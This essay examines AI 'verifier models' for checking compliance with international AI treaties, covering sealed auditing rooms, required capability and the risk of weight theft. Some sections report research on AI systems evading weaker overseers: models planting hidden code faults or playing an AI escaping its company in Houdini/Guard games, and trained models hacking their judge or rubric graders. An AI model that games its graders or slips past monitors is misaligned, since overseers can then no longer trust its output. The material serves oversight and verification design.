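# How capable a treaty-verifying AI should be, and who can safely hold its weights

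## What a verifier model does and why someone might steal it

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. States have done this for nuclear weapons for decades. Since about 2023, a handful of researchers have been working out how states might do it for artificial intelligence, in case rival powers one day agree to limit what their AI data centres do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason for verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND and two other institutions. A state that holds back alone may put itself at a strategic disadvantage, so it will want evidence that its rival is holding back too.

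Most of that evidence is secret. To show what a data centre has been doing, its owner would have to reveal customers' data, training methods and the weights of its models, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or alter it by fine-tuning, which is further training that costs far less than training a model from scratch. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from one of its advisory boards, calls for checks that preserve both the security of AI systems and their developers' proprietary information. There is also far more evidence than people could read. Several proposals therefore have an AI model, called a verifier model, read the evidence inside a sealed room and release only its conclusion. Technical papers also call it an inspector model or an AI auditor. Nobody has reported building one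 for a treaty. So far there are only designs, and prototypes of some of the parts.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that each will run only AI models that both have approved, and that neither will use even those models for covert influence campaigns. B checks A's compliance with a verifier model, which examines a sample of records inside one of A's data centres. A is then the inspected side (the "Prover" in technical papers) and B the verifying side (the "Verifier"). A also runs its own verifier model in B's data centres, so each state plays both roles. A verifier model's custody arrangement is the set of rules and physical facts that determine where its weights are, who can use them and who guards them.

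### From network traffic to a verdict

Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) follows a single request to an AI model through the verification system. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and Cankaya asks readers to find mistakes in it. He assumes the worst case, in which each state acts together with all its companies and has the best hackers in the world.

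B first records traffic without reading it. A device called a network tap sits on the link between A's AI servers and the outside. For each batch of data that passes, the tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the data changes but reveals nothing about the contents. Only the hashes leave the building. A receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes from its own records to check that B's device sends nothing else. The tap has fixed logic and runs no software, so an attacker has very little to exploit. A keeps the traffic in readable form, along with a manifest in which A states what each stretch of traffic contained.

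At any later date, B can pick some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. A modest sample can be enough, however large the data centre is. A fails the challenge if it cannot produce data that matches the hashes. Because B can re-examine old records with newer software, a cheater has to guess what inspectors will be able to detect years later.

A brings the challenged records into an auditing environment, a sealed computing room where machines examine secret evidence and from which only a short agreed verdict may leave. Cankaya puts this room inside A's own data centre so that A's confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The room might be as small as three server racks. It holds at least three small clusters of computers from separate suppliers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. The design uses multiple clusters because there is no accepted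 method for proving that a complex chip has no hidden flaw, and neither rival will rely on the other's hardware. Each cluster receives the same inputs, reassembles the records and re-runs the AI computation to check that the declared model turns the declared input into the declared output.

An accurate record can still show forbidden activity. Checking whether A ran an approved model is mechanical, but deciding whether a few thousand messages formed part of an influence campaign takes judgement, and Cankaya expects simple pattern and keyword matching to struggle against an opponent trying to evade it. For this step he suggests "inspector agents", language models equipped to investigate records and report on them. He cites an early example by Hausenloy and Li, who set up Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, to read measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use and judge whether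 a machine was training a model or only running one. That is much easier than telling B whether the messages were part of an influence campaign.

The clusters then compare verdicts. If they agree, they send a message through a gateway that A controls, which removes any signal hidden in the timing or the light itself, and both states see the same message. It may contain only the hashes that B challenged if all is well, or it can include the hashes of suspect records if something is wrong. If the clusters disagree, no message is sent and the states investigate. A missing message can still leak information, because a dishonest machine of B's could fail on purpose to pass B one bit about A's data. Cankaya would have the states agree in advance on how many such failures to tolerate.

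B could use fixed software, human inspectors or an AI auditor to do the judging, and Baker and colleagues compare the three. The programmers of fixed software have to foresee every trick. Human inspectors can adapt, but they remember what they have seen, and proposals to stop them from revealing it go as far as physically isolating volunteers. An AI auditor can also adapt, and its operators can wipe its memory afterwards. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear when AI agents will be capable and reliable enough for the work, and they note the cybersecurity problems of deploying them. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes a compromise in which automated reviews call in people only when necessary.

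Two other proposals put a capable model between parties who distrust each other. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, most of them at Google, describe "Trusted Capable Model Environments". Their simplest example is an old cryptography puzzle in which two people want to know who is richer without disclosing what they own. They agree on a model, the exact prompt, the permitted inputs (two whole numbers) and the permitted outputs (the word "first" or the word "second"). Cryptography can already solve that puzzle, but a model could also handle questions nobody can write down as a formula, and B has that kind of question. The environment must keep no memory between uses, control exactly what flows in and out, and contain a model that is both capable and trustworthy. Shumailov and colleagues say that all of these requirements can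 be only partly met at present.

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes something closer to an accountancy firm. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and tell it what to find out. The auditor goes through all of one party's data, asks for anything that seems missing, and writes a report for both. The data is then deleted from its servers. Forethought rates this as harder than most of its other ideas because the useful versions need very high reliability.

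### Three secrets in one room

Once B's verifier model is running in A's data centre, the auditing environment contains three things that somebody wants to keep to themselves.

Cankaya's design exists to keep A's data and models secret. He tolerates practically no leaks to the verifying side, and thinks even a few bits could matter.

B needs to keep its tests secret, because if A knows what the verifier model looks for, A can prepare records that pass. But A can reasonably ask to examine B's software before it is given access to A's secrets. If the software were an ordinary program, A could read the code and the two states could agree on a version, but to examine a model as thoroughly, A would need B to hand over the weights.

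The design gives B less assurance about the remaining secret, the weights themselves. Cankaya's design copies every input from either state to every cluster in the room. If B's verifier model is one of those inputs, a full copy of its weights ends up on the machine that A supplied and trusts. Cankaya does not draw this conclusion, and a revised design might well avoid the problem. But his list of threats mentions weight theft only by the verifying side, and the only aim it gives a dishonest inspected side is to break the rules unnoticed.

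Sealing the room helps B to some extent. Cankaya thinks engineers can realistically limit hidden channels leading out of a data centre to less than a few kilobits per second. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, is 100 gigabytes, which would take about 25 years to leak at one kilobit per second. A thief would do better to carry out a storage drive or intercept the weights on their way in. Cankaya leaves open how to feed code and data into the room securely.

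Baker and colleagues raise the theft of a verifier model in a footnote to an appendix. After suggesting that a capable AI model could look through a state's training data for anything malicious, they ask how to keep the weights of this "inspector" from thieves. They answer that the weights are one more private detail of the verifying side's tests, and that "successful implementations" of technology for protecting confidential data would protect them too. They name two candidates. A trusted cluster is a small set of computers that both states secure. The verifying side provides, guards and operates the machines, while the inspected side watches everything that goes in or out. Confidential Computing relies on secure enclaves, hardware features meant to keep data and weights unreadable even to the machine's owner.

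This is right as far as it goes, since a room that nothing can leave protects everything in it. But the claim depends mostly on the word "successful". In the same paper, Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the things that still need building, and expect that attackers could break current enclaves. The footnote also doesn't mention that stolen test questions help A to cheat on one agreement only until B writes new ones, while stolen weights are useful for anything the model can do and B cannot change them after the theft.

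How much protection B needs therefore depends on what it puts in the room. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for opponents who want to stay hidden. Such an opponent holds back when

p × C > G

where p is the probability of detection, C the cost of exposure and G the expected gain. Cankaya applies the rule to cheating on the agreement, but it fits theft too. G then includes the gain from theft: what the stolen weights would let the thief do beyond what its own models and public ones already allow. If B uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, that part of G is zero. It is also small for a narrow model, meaning one that can do a single kind of task and little else, even after someone tries to retrain it. If B installs a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, released or not, G could be very large. A room that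 is safe enough for the open-weight model might then be an invitation. Baker and colleagues give no scale for matching the protection to the model, and neither does Cankaya.

### Ways to lose the model, and who might take it

Theft of the weights is the most complete loss. The thief can run the model without limits, fine-tune away any restrictions and make further copies. A could also test doctored records on its own copy until it found some that passed, which would give it an advantage inside the agreement. Shumailov and colleagues raise the same worry about open models, whose weights let an adversary prepare deceptive inputs offline. This creates some difficulty for them because they also hold that running the system in secure enclaves restricts users to open models, since the parties cannot fully confirm what is running if its weights are secret.

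The model's ability can also leak through its answers. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers and can copy much of its ability without access to the weights. Short verdicts make this difficult. One protocol that Cankaya cites, *Agentic Witnessing*, allows its auditor only four replies (true, false, unsure and error), which carry at most two bits each. Nobody could rebuild a general-purpose model from those. A might still learn something narrower. It knows every record it submitted and sees the verdict on each, so with enough varied verdicts it could train an imitation of B's inspector to practise against. An auditor that asks follow-up questions and writes a report, as in Forethought's sketch, reveals much more.

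A lawful holder could misuse the verifier model without stealing it. Whoever runs the auditing environment could use the model for other work between inspections, such as writing software or looking for weaknesses in a rival's networks. Seals on the room would not prevent this. Restricting the jobs the machines accept would help, for instance through a rule that they run only programs both states have signed.

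Who could do any of these things depends largely on where the model is. In Cankaya's design, the host state, A, is the obvious suspect, since it owns the building and supplies one of the clusters. With a trusted cluster, the verifying side runs the machines, so B's weights stay on hardware that B controls, but A has to send its secrets there. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, also proposes a shared site, a data centre that both sides have verified. Shumailov and colleagues note that there is no settled practice for who should run their system, and suggest a neutral host. If A and B build the verifier model together, or a third country lends it, B has as much reason to copy it as A does.

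A third state or a criminal group might also try to steal the model. Either would have no treaty to lose if caught, so C in the rule above may be close to zero. Cankaya also worries about insiders, such as inspectors and guards who work for the other side, and proposes that teams of people from different backgrounds watch one another. Baker and colleagues concede that bribery could defeat the guarding of a trusted cluster, but reply that the inspected side already runs this risk with secrets in its own data centres. That argument is weaker for a state that has sent its weights abroad.

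Unlike the others, the host can also seize the hardware openly. Cankaya's rule assumes an opponent who wants to stay hidden, but a state that has decided to leave the agreement no longer does. A could send soldiers into its own data centre, remove the racks and keep them. B would know within minutes, but would still lose the weights unless something in the room had made them unreadable first.

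## Working out how much ability the job needs

If A seizes the room, B loses whatever model was in it, so B has reason to install no more ability than its checks require. Many checks on an AI agreement require no AI ability, while others need a model that can read a conversation and work out its purpose. How capable the verifier model must be therefore depends on what the treaty says and how good AI has become, and B has to work it out for each check.

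### Checks that need little or no AI

The simplest check compares two hashes. A declares that a server ran an approved model, and B has a list of the approved models' hashes, so the check is whether the hash of the weights on the server is on that list. Rules about quantities are nearly as simple to check. Baker and colleagues mention a rule that a developer must train a model with fewer than a set number of operations. Once B trusts the records, checking this only requires counting the operations.

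Recomputing a declared output is harder, because two runs of the same model on the same input often give slightly different numbers. Computer chips round after each addition, so a + (b + c) can differ from (a + b) + c in the last digit. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it is handling together. If B has to accept small differences, somebody must decide how large they can be, and a cheater gains some room to hide things.

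In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that these differences are almost never random. He ran a range of language models on rented NVIDIA chips with ordinary, unmodified software. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software versions, number format, division of the model among chips and number of simultaneous requests. The exceptions were some models in a compressed integer format, whose software lets several parts of the chip add to one total in no fixed order. Of the things A would have to record, only the number of simultaneous requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes a single integer per step.

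B doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the AI chips' rounding, and on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a similar simulator that matched real chips bit for bit on 100,000 random matrix multiplications. Such simulators are slow, but an auditor has to reproduce each computation only once.

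Recomputation therefore gives a plain pass or fail. It uses only A's own weights, so A has no model of B's to steal. The amount of computation also looks manageable. Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 typical requests a day to a large model would occupy about three server processors, or at least thirty once he allows for the work of imitating the rounding. His results so far cover only running models, and only on NVIDIA chips. Training uses more of the racing additions, although he notes that leading developers already prefer alternatives because these make training more stable.

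Some rules depend on what type of data a record contains. For example, the treaty might bar training on the genomes of dangerous viruses. A genome looks nothing like English prose or computer code, so a small classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, can pick out genetic data without understanding it. A much stronger model would add little. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describe skill at a task as flat up to some minimum of general ability, then rising, then flat again once there is nothing left to improve. They saw roughly this pattern when language models wrote programs to play a simple counting game. Once the models were able enough to find the perfect strategy, further ability made no difference. If skill at a treaty check levels off in the same way, ability beyond that point doesn't help B and only increases what B could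 lose.

### Checks that need understanding

The treaty between A and B also forbids covert influence campaigns, which B can't detect by sorting records by type. A message urging people to vote a certain way might come from a party volunteer or from a government office posing as one, and the words could be identical. To tell the difference, B needs a model that can read many records together, work out who is writing to whom, and take innocent explanations seriously. Code raises the same problem, because a program that searches for software flaws may be part of a defensive test or of preparation for an attack. A model that can judge these cases has general understanding, which also makes its weights worth stealing.

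The hardest case is when A has used a stronger AI of its own to make forbidden work look ordinary. Perhaps only a frontier model would detect this. How capable the verifying AI must be depends mostly on whether that is true, because B could do everything else with tools that few thieves would want.

### When more checks can make up for a weaker model

B might hope to compensate for a weak model by checking more records. Suppose a share p of A's records break the rules (a different p from the one in the deterrence rule above). If B checks k records at random and recognises every violation it meets, its chance of finding at least one is

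1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and k at 300, that comes to 95%. After 300 clean checks, B can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 1% of the records, whether A has a million records or a trillion. In general, B needs about 3/p checks for this level of confidence. Cankaya applies the same formula to recomputation. His 3,200 requests would have a 96% chance of exposing a state that misreports one record in a thousand.

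A language model won't recognise every violation. If it recognises each one with probability r, the number of checks becomes about

3 / (r × p)

A model that detects only a fifth of the violations it is shown (r = 0.2) needs 1,500 checks when p is 1%, five times as many as a perfect model. B may find it much cheaper to buy five times the computing than to protect a frontier model.

But the formula assumes that each violation has an independent chance of being caught. A model that always recognises one type of disguise in five and never recognises the other four still has an average r of 0.2. If A picks one type at random and uses it throughout, B's chance of catching A stays at 20%, whether the model makes 1,500 checks or 1.5 million. That chance falls towards zero if A knows which types work. Running more copies of the model doesn't help, because they all have the same weights and miss largely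 the same disguises.

Larger samples also produce more false alarms. A model that wrongly flags one innocent record in a hundred will make about 15 false accusations in 1,500 checks. Each time, A would have to respond, probably by revealing more of its secrets, and after a few such rounds it might reasonably refuse.

### The case for a strong verifier

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made the best-known argument for high capability. His argument is about guardrails, which are systems that check what an AI agent is about to do and can stop it. When he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reported his view that an effective guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors.

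In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposed building the guardrail from an AI with no goals or memory that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it "Scientist AI". In their design, it would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would break the rule under at least one reading, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold. Until such a system exists, they suggest adapting ordinary language models, which they describe as not perfectly reliable.

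In a later interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained why he wants a smart guardrail. Neural networks always make some mistakes, and an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find proposals that the guardrail wrongly passes. This is the blind-spot problem again, except that here the agent may search for the blind spots. Besides making the guardrail more capable, Bengio wants it to estimate how reliable its own answer is and to reject any proposal it is unsure about.

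A treaty verifier has an easier job than a guardrail in some ways. A guardrail must rule on every action before it happens, and a single miss may be a disaster. B's model checks a sample afterwards, can take weeks over it, and has to catch A only once. Uncertainty is also less of a problem for B, because its model can pass a doubtful record to somebody else, while a guardrail that rejects everything doubtful stops useful work. But B's job is harder in that A is a state with its own frontier models and plenty of time to prepare its records. Bengio's rule is a sensible warning for B, but he wrote it for guardrails, and it doesn't establish that B needs a model equal to A's best.

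### What experiments show about weaker overseers

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. In each of four games, a model playing "Houdini" tried to get something past a model playing "Guard". They took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website that rates chatbots by having people vote between pairs of answers. As in chess, a player rated 400 points above its opponent should win about ten times in eleven. For each game, they fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role. They then projected how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model was 400 points above the first trusted Guard.

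| Game | What Houdini tries to do | Who gained more from general ability | Projected success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge in a contest between two debaters | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Survive as the one secret killer among five villagers | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Plant a hidden fault in a working program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Play an AI that wants to escape from its company | Guard | 9.4% |

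These rates look bad for a weak verifier, except in debate, where a judge guessing at random is right half the time. They are also optimistic, because they assume the best chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one. But they are linear projections, and the figure for code is hard to reconcile with the games, in which even the strongest attackers got past the weakest guards no more than about half the time. Stronger attackers more often wrote faults that worked, but they didn't hide them any better. Each rate is also for a single contest, whereas B can check thousands of records. If B's model recognised one violation in ten, and its misses were independent, 3,000 checks would be enough to detect violations in 1% of records.

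The slopes are more useful to B than the success rates. In three of the four games, extra ability helped the overseer more than the opponent, which suggests that a moderately better verifier may be worth having even if it never catches up with A's best model. Code is the worrying exception. These results come from models such as GPT-4o, which Engels and colleagues prompted to play the villain and which current models far surpass. Many of the planted faults would have been obvious to a person.

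In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether an overseer's weakness depends on the gap at all, or only on how good the overseer is. Wang trained two small language models on school maths problems and rewarded them whenever a judge model approved their answers. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang tested twelve pairings of model and judge. In every pairing where Wang recorded the judge's acceptance rate, it rose, while the models' accuracy on new problems hardly rose or even fell across the twelve.

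Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to go less wrong (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the gap between judge and model was weaker, at −0.30, and could be zero. In one comparison that Wang specified in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model gave way 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and no judge had more than 8 billion weights, which is very small by current standards. Judges of similar size from different developers also performed very differently, so B can't specify a verifier by size alone.

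Wang's results also count against relying on a judge's strength. The best judge was about 15 times the size of the smaller of the two models it judged, yet the share of that model's wrong answers it accepted rose from 16% to 47%. It also accepted a wrong solution from the larger model that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A calculator would have caught that error, which is a good reason to run simple checks even when a capable model is available.

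In Wang's experiment, the models had their answers scored thousands of times. A treaty could allow A far fewer verdicts. With less chance for A to practise against the verifier, B might not need as strong a model. But if A stole the weights, it could practise without that limit.

### What can stand in for ability

The easiest way for B to make up for a less capable model is to re-examine A's stored records years later with a newer one. The newer model is unlikely to miss exactly the same things, so B's first model doesn't have to detect everything when the treaty begins. Late discovery may deter a state that fears exposure and sanctions, but it does much less to enforce rules whose violation would give A a decisive lead within months. A would also have to store readable copies of its customers' conversations for years, which would create a new target for spies.

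The treaty can also require A to declare what it is doing and explain it. Checking A's statement that ten thousand messages came from a particular company's customer-service system is easier than working out what the messages are for, especially if the statement leads to other records whose hashes B already holds. Cankaya gives a technical version of the same idea. The rounding in a model's output can reveal how many requests the chip was handling at once, but some software removes this trace. A treaty could require software that preserves it, so that B could determine the number by recomputation when it might otherwise have to infer it.

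Explanations help a weak judge less when those giving them are dishonest. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had weaker models judge between stronger ones on expert-level questions. The judges were right 49.2% of the time when the stronger models argued for fixed positions, and 62.1% of the time when the stronger models worked together to find exactly where they disagreed and could change their minds. The collaborative method could help the two states' experts settle a disputed finding. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the stronger models are broadly honest, and say that both methods are vulnerable if one isn't. B can't assume that a model supplied by A is honest, so it should give weight only to explanations it can check against something else.

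Inside the auditing environment, B's software could also use its access to the internals of A's model to rerun a suspicious request with one detail changed, or to compare the model's intermediate calculations with what A declared. Cankaya points out that A needn't store all of those calculations, because a hash of one value from late in the process is enough to confirm nearly everything before it. B can learn a good deal from these checks about what the model did with a request, but less about why A's staff sent it.

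People can review the remaining cases. Bengio and colleagues would have their guardrail pass ambiguous or risky cases to humans, and a treaty could do the same. In the example above, inspectors would read about 15 flagged records instead of 1,500, which also limits how many of A's secrets they learn. Baker and colleagues add forms of evidence that don't depend on reading records, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. These are valuable here because an engineer who knows about a secret project can report it however well the records hide it. States could start them with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal group of cheats.

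### From the treaty to a specification

B can now go through the agreement claim by claim. To make the list of claims complete, B can use Baker and colleagues' distinction between AI work that a state declares and work that it does not. For declared work, the verifying side must confirm that models and outputs were produced as claimed and that the models, data and code have the required properties. For undeclared work, it must confirm that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that no secret ones exist. For each claim, B picks the least capable check that could settle it and notes what that check leaves unresolved.

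| Claim by A | Least capable check | Left for a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Its data centres ran only approved models | Match hashes and recompute a sample of outputs | Nothing |
| Its known data centres did no other AI work | Compare the recorded work with the chips' capacity and power use | Nothing |
| It has no secret data centres | Intelligence, whistleblowers and satellite images | Nothing, since the records in the room can't answer this |
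| It did not train on virus genomes | Run a small classifier over the training data | Files that the classifier is unsure about |
| It ran no covert influence campaigns | Read a sample of conversations in context | Nearly all of it |

In this example, one rule and a few leftover cases from another require a general model. The negotiators might reduce that need further by rewriting the rule. For instance, if A had to declare every customer that sends political messages in bulk, B's model would mostly compare conversations with declarations.

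B should then test candidate models on the work that remains, starting with the weakest. Its staff can plant known violations among harmless records and measure r separately for each type of violation. They should use the best AI they have to prepare these tests, because catching clumsy fakes doesn't show that a model would catch a rival state's violations. B should put the lowest r into the formula, since an average would hide the types the model tends to miss. If that r is 0.2, B needs 1,500 checks and can probably use the weak model. If it is close to zero for some type, no practical number of checks will help, and B has to choose between a new duty to explain, human review, a later re-examination and a stronger model. It should use the stronger model only if the other three would come too late or reveal too much, and only for the records that need it.

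## Estimating what a thief would gain

B needs at least a rough estimate of G to apply the rule p × C > G, and for a verifier model the gain from theft may be most of G. That gain is only what the weights add to the models a thief already has or can download or rent, so the same weights can be worth very different amounts to different thieves. Suppose B's verifier is about as good as the best model of the world's leading AI company. The government of that company's country would gain little extra ability from a copy. A third state with no AI industry, whose best alternative is a downloaded model, might gain a lot. B has to estimate the gain for each thief it worries about and for each way a thief might use the weights: running the model, training another model with it, studying its mistakes, or extracting secrets from it.

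### Running the stolen model

A thief with the weights and enough chips can use the model for research, software or cyber operations. There is already demand for AI in cyber operations. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies have found state-associated groups using AI tools for this purpose.

Stolen weights would let a thief use a model without the owner's safeguards and monitoring. If the developer has never released the model, the thief would also gain ability that is not for sale. Few thieves would steal weights to save money, because paying for access is cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models through a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt with Anthropic's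 Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85 at list prices.

The baseline is high, though. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 result in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The fixes had not yet reached users. Every thief already has that ability, so B should count only what its verifier can do beyond it.

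### Using the verifier to train a stronger model

A thief could also use the weights to help train a different model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. For a sum, a short program can set the reward by comparing the model's answer with the right one. A proof or a research plan usually has no answer key, so the developer needs a judge, and a good verifier can serve as one.

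Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They first had mathematicians score sample proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. They then trained a verifier to write an analysis of each proof and give its own score, for which it earned

1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

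A verifier that gave 0.5 to a worthless proof earned half the reward. But it could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a "meta-verifier", a model that checks whether the errors are real, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Shao and colleagues next trained a solver, using the verifier's score as the reward. Say the solver writes four proofs of one theorem and the verifier gives them 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.375. Training makes the solver more likely to write proofs like the two above the average, especially the best one, and less likely to write proofs like the other two. The team had 17,503 problems and did not need to supply a correct proof for any of them. About a quarter of the solver's reward depended on how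 accurately it graded its own work, so it got more reward for reporting a mistake than for hiding it.

As the solver improved, its errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues therefore ran the verifier many times on each new proof, kept the objections that the meta-verifier confirmed, and trained the verifier on the results. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced the human experts entirely.

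The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computing, with 64 first attempts at each problem, 64 checks of each attempt, and up to 16 rounds of revision.

A thief with such a verifier would skip the expert scoring and much of the training. It is less clear how much the verifier would improve the thief's own model. Shao and colleagues started the solver as a copy of the verifier in each round, and the final model did both jobs. Their results show that a developer can turn skill at judging into skill at solving, but not how much a stolen verifier would improve an unrelated solver. A thief with the weights could also start a solver as a copy of the verifier.

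Others have since extended the method. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, a system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think that runs a generator, a verifier and a reviser in a loop and has moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), researchers used DeepSeek's procedure with a model of only 30 billion weights and also found that automatic grading can produce inflated scores. An AI grader gave DeepSeekMath-V2 an average score of 73.8 on a set of hard problems, nearly 12 points above the human rating. A stricter way of combining the grades lowered the score to 57.7.

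A small verifier can be a very good judge. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), researchers trained one from a 35-billion-weight model, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. This setup judged proofs substantially better than GPT-5.5, a far more general model, running at a very high effort setting. So B can't assume that a small model would be useless to a thief as a grader.

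A stolen grader is worth most where other checks are poor. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares simple rule-based graders with AI graders. On competition problems with mostly numerical answers, the choice of grader made little difference, and the resulting models averaged between 28.7 and 30.5. A strong AI grader mattered much more when the answers were hard to check. Programming has good free graders, tools that prove whether a program meets its specification, so a thief wouldn't need a treaty verifier to train a model to write such programs. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), rewards based on these tools raised a model's success on new programming problems from 66.1% to 93.5%.

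No free tool can determine whether a set of messages is an influence campaign, so a stolen verifier that can would give a thief a grader that is hard to find elsewhere. But a model trained to pass the verifier's compliance checks would learn to look compliant, which wouldn't help it design chips or medicines. A verifier that is a general model with instructions for inspectors is more dangerous, because a thief can replace the instructions and use it to grade any work it is able to assess.

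Any grader also becomes less useful as a model trains against it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a model in training adapts to its judge until it earns points for answers that independent judges don't credit. Wang's small judges were exploited in the same way. A thief who trains a model for long against one unchanging verifier may end up with a model that is mainly good at scoring well with that verifier.

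### Learning what it misses and what it was taught

The inspected side, A, might steal the verifier solely to develop a model that is good at pleasing it, since a copy lets A practise in private and without limit. A weaker verifier probably misses more, so a copy of it may be more useful for this purpose than a copy of a strong one.

Replacing the model may not end this gain. The experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used rubrics, written lists of what a good answer must contain. Even with a stronger verifier, judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Some of the faults were in the instructions the rubrics gave. If B replaces the model but keeps the old instructions, what A knows may still be useful. B has to keep the instructions secret too, and be ready to change both.

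The weights may also contain secrets. Language models memorise some of their training data, and a thief with the weights can make unlimited attempts to extract it. If B trained its verifier on real violations its spies had uncovered, or on the cleverest disguises its own experts could invent, the weights might reveal what B knows about A's methods, and perhaps how B found out. How much a verifier would reveal depends on its training, and nobody has measured this for a model of this kind. B can avoid most of the risk by training only on material that would do little harm if leaked, though that may make the verifier less effective.

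If B installs a weaker model, a thief could do less by running it, and usually less by using it to train another model. But this does nothing to protect the secrets, and it may make the verifier easier to fool.

| Use of the stolen weights | Who gains most | Does a weaker verifier help? | What ends the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | A thief with no comparable model | Yes | Public models catch up |
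| Training another model | A state that trains its own models and lacks good graders | Only if it is also a worse judge | Equally good graders become public |
| Studying what it misses | The inspected side | No, and it may make things worse | The verifying side changes the model and its instructions |
| Extracting secrets | The inspected side and other rivals | No | The secrets go out of date |

### How quickly the gain shrinks

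As public models improve, a thief gains less from the abilities of a stolen model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyber attacks unaided, and gave access only to a limited group of defenders. By September, Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind. Someone who stole Mythos Preview's weights in April would have had about five months before a comparable model was free to download, and would have gained much less by stealing them in October.

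Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest measurement of this lag, from 3 December 2026. It takes a downloadable model's score on an index of AI progress and finds the day a publicly available closed model first did as well. The best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, they were only 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that Kimi matched. The lag has grown since because no better open-weight model has come out. For B, 64 days is the more useful figure because it is how long Claude Fable 5.1 stayed ahead of every downloadable model. Most other flagship open-weight models since 2024 have arrived two to six months behind closed ones.

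Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, up from three in its previous study. Its method is lenient because it counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average rose to six months. It adds that both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones.

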